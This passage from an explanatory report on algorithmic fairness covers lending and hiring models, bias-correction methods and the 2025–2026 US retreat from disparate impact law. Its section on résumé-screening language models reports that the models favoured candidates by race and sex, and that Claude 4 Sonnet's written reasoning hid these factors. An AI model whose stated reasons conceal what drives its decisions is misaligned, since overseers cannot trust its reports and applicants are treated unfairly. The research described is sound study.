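| Alternative | 484 | 495 | 505 | 514 | 527 | 505 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept an alternative that is 5 points worse. Upstart compares the models on each of the five parts separately. The alternative is worse on every part, by 4 to 7 points, so the difference is almost certainly real and Upstart would not treat the models as equal.

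The monitor argues that a lender accepts this much uncertainty whenever it launches a model, so it can't call a smaller loss unacceptable. Upstart answers that it depends on outside investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Upstart's test is better at detecting a difference, but a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor's limit doesn't measure importance either, since it depends on how precisely the lender measures its errors. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of 5 would have cut the limit from 10 points to about 5. A limit based on defaults or profit would address the disagreement more directly.

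### How much accuracy an organisation must give up

Courts and regulators have not settled how good an alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) quotes standards ranging from "equally effective" to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". It reports that lenders tend to accept an alternative if

- it is within one or two percentage points of the current model on the chosen measure,
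- it falls within the current model's confidence interval, or
- it still outperforms an earlier version of the lender's system.

Models X and Y in the invented lending example would both pass the first two tests, although Y would reduce the lender's profit by 14 per cent. The same loss of accuracy can be trivial for one business and serious for another.

Requiring an alternative to perform exactly as well as the current model would also cause problems, because developers chose the current model for scoring best on their measure, and an alternative will usually score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, and their testing may become "window-dressing". Sharma notes an argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, however the lender defines that objective. Under that argument,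 a lender whose objective is the highest possible accuracy could reject almost every alternative in advance.

The law gives some support for requiring a less discriminatory rule even when it costs a company money. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early employment case, a federal appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense does not justify discrimination. Black and colleagues add that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, proposed alternatives that would have reduced lenders' interest revenue. But courts have also rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the gap.

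### Who must search

Title VII and the federal housing department's 2013 rule both put the burden of demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative on the complaining party. Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search, because a model is hardly "necessary" if the company could have found an equally good one with a smaller gap. They cite *Lorillard*, which required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and the 1978 guidelines, which made a search for alternatives part of validation. Their proposal would also require the company to document why it stopped searching. Whether the search was reasonable would depend on the size of the gap, the company's resources and what its competitors do.

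There are strong practical reasons for this. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have not obtained the data they need to measure a gap by age, so they could hardly train a better model. Even with the company's cooperation, the monitor in the Upstart case took almost two years to find an alternative, and by then the model had changed.

Researchers disagree about how to treat models that a company tested and rejected. Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use such a model as evidence that the company knew of a less discriminatory option. Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for rejecting such models, because even companies that search carefully often pass over the model that later turns out best. A court could reconcile these positions by asking what the company's measurements showed when it rejected the model.

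A duty to search would probably change hiring and housing more than lending. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending, found that financial institutions have a minimum set of anti-discrimination practices that other industries largely lack. But financial institutions vary widely in how they search for alternatives.

### Whether choosing a model by its group outcomes is disparate treatment

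A company has to look at race or sex to compare models' impact ratios. Critics may argue that choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants is a decision based on race. Chien and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether race-aware systems are unlawful disparate treatment.

Black and colleagues distinguish between choosing a rule and making a decision about a person. The chosen model has no field for race and gives the same result to any two applicants with the same data. They argue that such a model differs from the university admissions policies the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, under which an applicant's race could decide the outcome. That ruling also rested on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which does not apply directly to private companies.

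They accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Penalising group differences during training is therefore legally riskier than choosing among models trained without such a penalty. The technical difference is smaller than the legal one, since picking the model with the highest impact ratio out of 10,000 also optimises for group outcomes.

Timing may matter more. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had qualified. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A company that compares models before using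 one on real applicants is closer to what the Court allowed than to what New Haven did.

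## Correcting the data, the model and the decisions

An organisation that finds an unjustified gap between groups can correct the training data (pre-processing), the training method (in-processing) or the decisions themselves (post-processing). The choice depends partly on what the organisation controls. An employer that buys a finished model can't retrain it but can usually change the cut-off. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8 per cent intervened during training and 37.9 per cent changed the data.

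### Better targets and missing cases

The most direct correction is to change the outcome the model predicts. For example, the maker of the hospital software studied by Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with an index of cost and health. This works only if someone has recorded the better outcome.

Collecting missing cases helps when past decisions have left gaps in the records. In an earlier example, a bank rejected 300 of group B's 500 applicants, so the share of the group who would repay could be from 36 to 96 per cent. Suppose the bank now lends to a random 50 of those 300 people, and 40 of them repay. The range narrows to roughly 77 to 91 per cent. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $5,000, the experiment costs the bank $10,000. But more records won't help if the labels are biased.

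### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight of a record is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the following example, group A makes up 60 per cent of the data and half of all labels are favourable.

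| | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, favourable | 36% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Group A, unfavourable | 24% | 30% | 1.25 |
| Group B, favourable | 14% | 20% | 1.43 |
| Group B, unfavourable | 26% | 20% | 0.77 |

Before weighting, 60 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B have favourable labels. After weighting, the figure is 50 per cent for both groups. During training, a mistake on a group B case with a favourable label counts 1.43 times as much as an unweighted mistake. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but not when the model makes decisions.

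Reweighing can fail completely if the features determine the label. If a lender used to approve everyone who earned over $40,000 and nobody else, a decision tree will learn that rule whatever the weights. If the groups' base rates really differ, the weighted model will overestimate one group's chances and underestimate the other's. It can also give a few unusual records a lot of influence when a group has few favourable cases. The effect of weights depends on which fairness measure the developer wants to improve, according to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025).

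### Quantile repair

Feldman and colleagues instead change the features so that each has the same distribution in every group. Repairing a single numerical feature takes three steps.

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Find the value at that rank in each group, and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Replace the person's value with the median.

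They illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 points and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each sex stays the same, but the score no longer reveals anyone's sex.

A full repair may remove a lot of useful information, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one:

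new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5.

The repair works only on features with a natural order, so it can't handle a variable such as occupation. It treats each feature separately, and combinations of repaired features may still reveal a person's group. It also requires knowing everyone's group at the time of the decision, because the same original score leads to different repaired scores for women and men. Sharma's feature adjuster doesn't need to know the group at that point.

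An organisation can also rank people within some other category. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to the Texas rule that admits the top ten per cent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule ranks applicants within their school, which correlates with race, instead of within their racial group.

### Penalties, constraints and adversarial training

A developer can also make the learning algorithm consider the gap while it searches for an accurate model. With a penalty, the algorithm minimises

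prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

Suppose one model has an error rate of 18 per cent and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 19 per cent and a gap of 8 points. The algorithm selects the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.190 and 0.194, so it selects the first. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.220 and 0.206, so it selects the second. By choosing λ, the developer therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

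A constraint instead limits the gap directly. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model with a gap of, say, no more than 5 points. A limit is easier to explain to a regulator than a value of λ, but a strict one may make the model much less accurate.

Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the outcome, and the other estimates each person's group from that prediction. Training rewards the first model for predicting accurately and for making the second model fail. When the second model can do no better than chance, the predictions contain little information about group membership.

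All three methods need group data during training, access to the training process and time for tuning. They can produce a model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, which makes them attractive to organisations that can't lawfully use that attribute in decisions.

### Models that may not use group membership

A model that is trained to reduce a disparity between groups, but can't use group membership when making decisions, can close the gap only by using other features that correlate with membership. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that this indirectly treats groups differently and can reorder people within each group for irrelevant reasons.

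*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates the problem with an example from computer science, where human-computer interaction has historically attracted more women than machine learning. In an invented version of that example, 100 women and 100 men apply for 80 places, and an applicant's field is unrelated to ability.

| | Women, interaction | Women, machine learning | Men, interaction | Men, machine learning |
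|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Selected by the original model | 18 (30%) | 12 (30%) | 10 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
| Selected by the corrected model | 36 (60%) | 4 (10%) | 16 (80%) | 24 (30%) |

The original model selects 30 women and 50 men. The corrected model closes this gap by favouring human-computer interaction, and selects 40 of each. But the correction cuts the chance of selection to a third of its former level for women in machine learning, the more male-dominated field, while men in human-computer interaction do best of all.

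If the employer could use applicants' sex, it could select the 40 highest-scoring women and the 40 highest-scoring men without giving a bonus for an irrelevant field. Lipton and colleagues conclude that models trained with group data but not allowed to use it in decisions generally lose more accuracy than necessary for a given reduction in the gap.

### Separate thresholds and randomised decisions

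Post-processing changes how an organisation uses a finished model's scores. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, scores average 700 in group A and 650 in group B. Setting each group's cut-off at its own average would select half of each group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to equal selection rates as a goal. A lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. And if more people in one group would repay, even a perfect predictor would fail it. They propose two other criteria:

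- Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. In other words, the true positive rates are equal.
- Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so people who would default have the same chance of approval too.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity. Suppose that, among people who would repay, scores average 720 in group A and 690 in group B, with a standard deviation of 100 in each. A single cut-off of 700 approves 58 per cent of these people in A and 46 per cent in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 670 raises its approval rate among these people to 58 per cent, the same as A's.

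Equalised odds may require random decisions. Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of the people in group A who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default, while in group B it approves 70 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. The lender can equalise both rates by following the model for a random two-thirds of group A and tossing a coin for the rest. Group A's approval rates become ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 50 = 70 per cent and ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 50 = 30 per cent.

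Deciding some group A applications by coin toss makes decisions about that group worse without helping group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for group B, because the lender now loses money when its predictions are poor. But creditworthy people in group A who lose the coin toss are also harmed, and few lenders would want to explain the rejection to them.

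The developer needs data on scores, groups and outcomes to set each group's threshold. After that, the system needs only each person's score and group, and nobody has to retrain the model. The method can't add information that the original score lacks. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that it can improve fairness between groups but reduce fairness between individuals. If the threshold is 700 for group A and 670 for group B, the system rejects a person in group A with 690 points and approves a person in group B with 675. That may count as disparate treatment under American law.

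Meta agreed to adjust its outputs after the US government sued it in June 2022 over housing advertisements on Facebook. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that the company's algorithms disproportionately showed Black users ads for homes in mostly Black areas and white users ads for homes in mostly white areas. Meta added a second algorithm, the Variance Reduction System, which rebalances an ad's audience to better match the people eligible to see it.

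### How the methods compare

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight conventional methods on data about income, reoffending and credit. The table shows some of the results for predicting which people in a census earn over $50,000. The gaps are between women and men, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
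|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Adjusting correlations in the data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalising error rates after training | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Changing borderline decisions after training | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |

On the income data, adversarial training nearly closed one gap but more than doubled the other. Closing both is difficult because more men than women in this data earn over $50,000. On the reoffending data, it widened the gap in selection rates between the sexes from 28.4 to 34.8 percentage points. A developer therefore has to choose one measure first and check the others afterwards.

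In the largest direct test, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six data sets. They took the most accurate model for each task, ignoring fairness, and gave each group its own threshold. At every size of gap in error rates between groups, the result matched or beat all the methods they tested that changed the data or the training. This contradicts the view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that methods applied during training best balance fairness and accuracy.

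Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage because they started from models of different quality and required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, while other methods did so only approximately. The stricter requirement may partly explain why equalising error rates after training lowered accuracy by more than two points in the table. Thresholds also took much less computing time, whereas one popular constraint method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. But Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and gaps in error rates, and thresholds are no use to an organisation that can't use group membership in its decisions.

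Most corrections help one group partly at another's expense. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues applied eight methods to 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. On average, reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 34.8 to 38.5 per cent and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9 to 44.6 per cent. Adversarial training lowered the advantaged group's rate to 46.2 per cent but raised the disadvantaged group's only to 35.4 per cent. In four of the tasks, it significantly reduced the disadvantaged group's rate.

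Applying the newest of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group alone kept the gains without taking anything from the other group. It raised the overall selection rate by only about one percentage point compared with applying the method to everyone. A lender might accept that increase, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire more than ten people.

### New data and changed populations

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new applicants. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, especially with small samples. Some fairness penalties doubled the shortfall compared with ordinary training.

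Small groups make the problem worse. In the upper limit that Laakom and colleagues derive for the shortfall, the sizes of the two groups enter through the term

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).

For 1,000 people split equally, this is 0.004. With 950 people in one group and 50 in the other, it is 0.020, about five times as large. A developer who corrects a model for a small minority should therefore expect less of the improvement to last.

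The population can also change. If a model selects 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, its overall selection rate falls as the second group's share of the population grows. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) measure unfairness by this drift. They trained models to predict income in California and tested them on 11 other states. In states with a larger white population, models with constraints or adjusted thresholds selected fewer people than a target set in advance.

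Their own method, which combines models trained on differently weighted data, stayed closest to the target in every state. On an older census data set, however, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the goal was equal selection rates. A steady selection rate is also not always desirable, because the share of people who would repay a loan may differ between states.

### Language models that screen candidates

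An employer that uses a language model can try to correct it with instructions, such as telling it not to consider race or sex. Earlier studies found that this worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated the test with more realistic prompts. The study gave models résumés that differed only in the name or other signals of race and sex, and compared how often each model recommended an interview.

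When Karvonen and Marks used simple prompts with a warning against bias, the differences between racial and gender groups were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same warnings. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Asking three commercial models to reason step by step removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

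The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text.

1. They averaged the activations for text about white people and for text about Black people, and took the difference. This gives a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex.
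2. They found the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to that midpoint and left everything else unchanged.

For example, if the averages along the race direction were 3 and −1, every activation's value along that direction would be set to 1. The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

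Such edits require access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't make them. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

The edits correct how a model responds to signs of race or sex, but they don't correct the effect of a neutral criterion. A language model that marks down every résumé with an employment gap will still reject a larger share of women than of men after the edits.

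Some researchers have also used language models to make fairer predictions from tables of data, by putting carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that conventional methods were 11 per cent more accurate and left gaps between groups about half as large. They got the same overall result when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other stronger models. They traced earlier, more favourable reports of the language-model approach to test samples with equal numbers from each group. The average gap in selection rates was more than twice as large on samples with realistic proportions than on the balanced ones.

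### When more approvals cause harm

A correction can close a gap in approvals and still leave the disadvantaged group worse off, because a loan harms a borrower who can't repay it. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this through changes in credit scores. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting).

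Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender approves 100 people in group B who each have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and their scores rise by 20 points on average. To match group A's approval rate, the lender approves another 100 people in group B who each have a 50 per cent chance, and their scores fall by 25 points on average. The additional loans turn the group's total gain of 2,000 points into a loss of 500.

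The result depends on who the additional borrowers are. If they had a 75 per cent chance of repaying, their scores would rise by 12.5 points on average and the group would gain more than before. Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, no change or decline. In some settings equal selection rates cause a decline that equal true positive rates would avoid. They also show that, under a mild assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never causes a decline, though it may help the group less than a corrected policy would.

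These findings don't justify leaving every gap alone. If the lender's scores underestimate group B, the additional borrowers are more likely to repay than their scores suggest, and Liu and colleagues find that such measurement error makes harm less likely. Their model also covers only one round of lending and counts only the effect on credit scores, so it leaves out benefits such as a car or a qualification that a borrower may gain from a loan that slightly damages their score. The harm also arises only where being selected can leave a person worse off, which an interview invitation rarely does.

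### Monitoring after deployment

Corrections need checking because they depend on conditions that change. If group B's average score in the bell-curve example rose from 650 to 670, a cut-off of 650 would select 58 per cent of the group, compared with 50 per cent of group A, so the correction would have created a gap in the other direction.

An organisation should keep its stage-by-stage counts up to date and compare scores with later outcomes where it can observe them. The counts are available immediately, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. Both checks are worth repeating whenever the model, the cut-off or the source of applicants changes. Chien and colleagues cite the "portability trap", the mistake of reusing an algorithm in a new setting without understanding the risks. A correction designed for one employer's applicants can fail at another employer for the same reason.

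Frequent checks will produce some false alarms, so a company could investigate the first significant gap but change the system only if the gap persists in new data.

### Changing or dropping the rule

Adjusting a model makes sense only if the rule that causes the disparity is worth keeping. If the employer with the employment-gap filter relaxed it for women until they passed at the same rate as men, the filter would still reject 60 men, 36 of whom would have done the job well. The employer would also still have no evidence that employment gaps predict job performance.

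Dropping the filter for everyone would remove the gap between men and women without using anybody's sex. It would also make the decisions more accurate, because accepting everyone would be right more often than the filter is. However, the employer would have to assess 180 more people at the next stage. If it has evidence that very long employment gaps matter, it could raise the limit from six months to several years, or test the skill it fears applicants have lost.

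The case for adjustment is stronger when the rule carries useful information. A lender that dropped its credit check would make more bad loans and could harm the people who received them.

Organisations have often ended up removing the rule. Duke Power had to stop using its diploma and test requirements, Earnest agreed to drop schools' default rates from its models, and the Dutch student grant agency replaced its risk profile with random checks. None had shown that its criterion was useful enough to justify keeping, so none needed a formula to balance outcomes between groups.

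## What the law requires and the dispute over measuring by group

Duke Power, Earnest and the Dutch grant agency dropped their rules only after a court, a state prosecutor or the press intervened. In the United States, federal agencies used to apply much of that pressure, but since 2025 they have been withdrawing it. The government's lawyers now argue that liability for unequal effects pushes organisations to discriminate by race. But Congress has not changed the statutes, and several states and the European Union have added duties for automated systems.

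### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He also directed them to reconsider pending cases and existing settlements that relied on the doctrine, and to explore whether federal law could override state versions of it, as Banks and colleagues report. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then dropped the doctrine from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

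In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its regulation on disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. The liability existed only in agencies' regulations, which agencies can repeal themselves. Private individuals have been unable to sue over it since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so after the repeal nobody could use the department's regulation to challenge the unequal effects of a neutral rule. The change matters for police use of risk scores and facial recognition, because many police forces receive Justice Department grants.

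The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, then issued two opinions in June 2026. The first, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, dated 9 June, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that Title VII covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The second, dated 12 June, concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability.

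### Credit and housing

The credit opinion challenges disparate impact in an area where its legal basis was already weak. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include disparate impact, but it never did the same for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders' liability has depended on Regulation B, which implements the act, and on congressional committee reports from the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed in November 2025 to remove the "effects test" from it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers unequal effects, so a rejected borrower can still ask a court to hold that it does, although the government now opposes that reading.

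Housing law is harder for an agency to undo. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed to withdraw its regulation on discriminatory effects, which sets out who has to prove what, and leave those details to the courts. But the Supreme Court held in the *Inclusive Communities* case that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, and the department can't overturn that ruling. Tenants like Mary Louis could still sue over a screening score if the regulation were withdrawn.

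### The employment commission's votes

The EEOC, which had more guidance to withdraw than other agencies, rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action in June 2026. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). A ban on applicants with arrest records is a typical facially neutral rule, and in the 1970s the agencies used one to explain when a small difference in pass rates could still matter.

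On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to end employers' annual demographic reports (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026; Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). Private employers with at least 100 workers have had to file the main report, the EEO-1, since 1966. It lists the number of employees by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). The proposal behind the vote also covered similar reports from unions, state and local governments, schools and universities, and the duty to keep supporting records (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*).

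The evidence for the second vote is weaker. TrustList reports that the commission also voted 2–1 that day to withdraw the four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines' other standards for selection procedures, but NPR's account of the meeting does not mention this vote. The vote would fit the commission's published plans. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a target of November 2026 for the final rule rescinding the standards and January 2027 for it to take effect.

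NPR gives no date for the end of the demographic reports, but January 2027 is probably the earliest they could end, because most final rules take effect at least 30 days after publication. The Guidelines also require employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The commission planned to repeal that requirement separately, after public comment.

Three other agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC's plan did not change those agencies' use of them. But the Office of Personnel Management, which now runs federal hiring policy, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules, citing the opinion of 9 June.

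### The constitutional argument

Few people dispute that the Constitution forbids government to treat people differently by race except in very narrow circumstances, or that government can't avoid this limit by making private firms do it instead. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact liability makes firms do it. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so nearly every employer is open to a claim. Proving that a requirement is valid takes time and money. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion validation study alone. An employer can avoid all this by selecting people from each group at similar rates, and the surest way to do that is to take race into account.

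The office's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam results, which led to *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Firefighters who had prepared for months lost their chance of promotion because too many of the high scorers were white. No court had found the exam unlawful, but the city feared a lawsuit. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the disparate impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales" and predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether they are consistent with equal protection, a question the majority left open.

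Two later decisions make the argument stronger than it was in 2009. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions and gave no special allowance to racial preferences meant to help disadvantaged groups. *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026) concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 so that voters could win by showing discriminatory results, without proving purpose. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated section 2 by weakening Black citizens' votes. The Supreme Court held that section 2 creates liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred".

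The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way. Banks and colleagues oppose that conclusion but see why a court might accept it. Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects, and if it could not justify race-conscious action, statutes with less explicit language may not either.

The argument is especially strong for software, because developers can easily measure and adjust group outcomes. The office holds that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a lender that trains 10,000 models and picks the one with the highest impact ratio has chosen by race, even though race is not an input to the model. The developer in an earlier example, who tunes a system until women pass at exactly 80 per cent of the men's rate, is doing what the office says employers will do.

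The office also objects to measuring impact by group. An employer must compare groups to know whether a practice has an adverse impact, so the office believes the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice.

### What the office's reading would change

The office treats the 1991 provisions as a way of uncovering hidden intent, rather than calling them void. Its reading makes each step of the three-step test harder for the person suing. The last column shows how this reading applies to the employment-gap filter.

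| Step | Established reading | The office's reading | The employment-gap filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Impact | A specific practice causes a substantial gap | The practice itself, not outside factors, causes the gap | The employer blames the unequal division of childcare |
| 2. Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Any rational business purpose is enough, and common requirements are presumed job-related | "Skills fade" is plausible, so the filter passes |
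| 3. Alternative | Another practice serves the same purpose with a smaller gap | The alternative must work equally well and cost no more | A skills test costs more, so the claim fails |

The change at the third step would remove most of the alternatives that a search finds. For example, Upstart's Model 2 lowered expected profit by 3.6 per cent, so a lender judged by the same standard could refuse to use it. Where the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable, the office would defer to the employer.

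One kind of claim would survive, because the office accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intent. Such alternatives should be more common for software than for written exams, since many models can be equally accurate. But plaintiffs would have to find one and prove that it is as good, and few have the data to train a model.

The opinion does not cover the age discrimination statute. Age is not a suspect classification under the Constitution, so the office saw no similar conflict there. The opinion therefore does not cover the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

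### Replies from former officials

On 1 July 2026 a group of former federal employment officials, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The group makes four main points against the office's reasoning.

- Title VII has since 1964 forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is not language about motive.
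- No other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*. The majority reconciled the two parts of the statute by letting an employer take race-conscious action only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.
- The office gives no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into decisions based on race.
- *Callais* concerned the deliberate drawing of electoral districts by race, which is a different activity from choosing a hiring test.

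The third point has some merit. In *Ricci*, one city gave way to the pressure and lost the case, which suggests that the ban on disparate treatment already deters the conduct the office fears. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has given NPR other examples, such as companies that paid managers for meeting diversity targets after 2020. But those companies were keeping public promises about diversity and may not have been thinking about disparate impact lawsuits. Good evidence either way will be hard to find, because an employer that quietly adjusts a test to avoid a claim has no reason to announce it.

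The statute's text is a more serious problem for the office. At the third step, the 1991 amendment requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989. The Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove v. Atonio* the next day, and Congress chose the date to exclude that decision. Yet the office cites *Wards Cove* for its requirement that an alternative be equally effective, taking cost into account. *Wards Cove* took this language from a 1988 opinion, but only a plurality of the justices had joined that part of it. Congress also stated that it meant to restore "business necessity" as *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove* had defined it. A court could still decide that the Constitution requires a narrower reading, as the Supreme Court did for voting rights in *Callais*, but that reading would conflict with the text.

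The former officials add that disparate impact law is among the few legal reasons employers have to check automated systems for unjustified barriers. They think the opinion would leave employers free to use unvalidated screening tools, including AI.

### Producing, relying on and attending to disparities

Banks and colleagues distinguish three situations that people tend to conflate in the constitutional argument. First, a system may produce unequal outcomes. Second, it may do so by relying on proxies for race. Third, a person may consider the disparity in order to reduce it, for example when choosing between models. No human decision-maker considers race in the first two, so only the third is open to challenge under the Supreme Court's colour-blind reading of the Constitution.

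Banks and colleagues imagine an employer whose screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a slightly less accurate model with a smaller gap. Under *Ricci*'s reasoning, either step could count as discrimination against the white applicants who lose out. If courts fully adopted that reading, an employer that never examined its software would be safer than one that found a gap and tried to close it.

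They are predicting one possible result of the Court's reasoning, and they think the Court should avoid it. They cite Pauline Kim, who argued in 2022 that correcting a model with group data does not classify anyone by race and should not trigger the strictest constitutional review. They also note that *Ricci* may apply only where an organisation changes the rules after people have taken the test.

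Their third category combines counting and responding, which should be considered separately. Counting how many women and men pass a filter treats nobody differently. The office itself accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, which requires someone to collect them. What an organisation may do with the result is a harder question. Suppose the employer with the gap filter learns that it excludes more women, finds that gaps do not predict performance and drops the filter for everyone. Its reason for doing so would apply equally if the filter excluded more men. Dropping the filter is much easier to defend than keeping a useful test and lowering the pass mark for one group.

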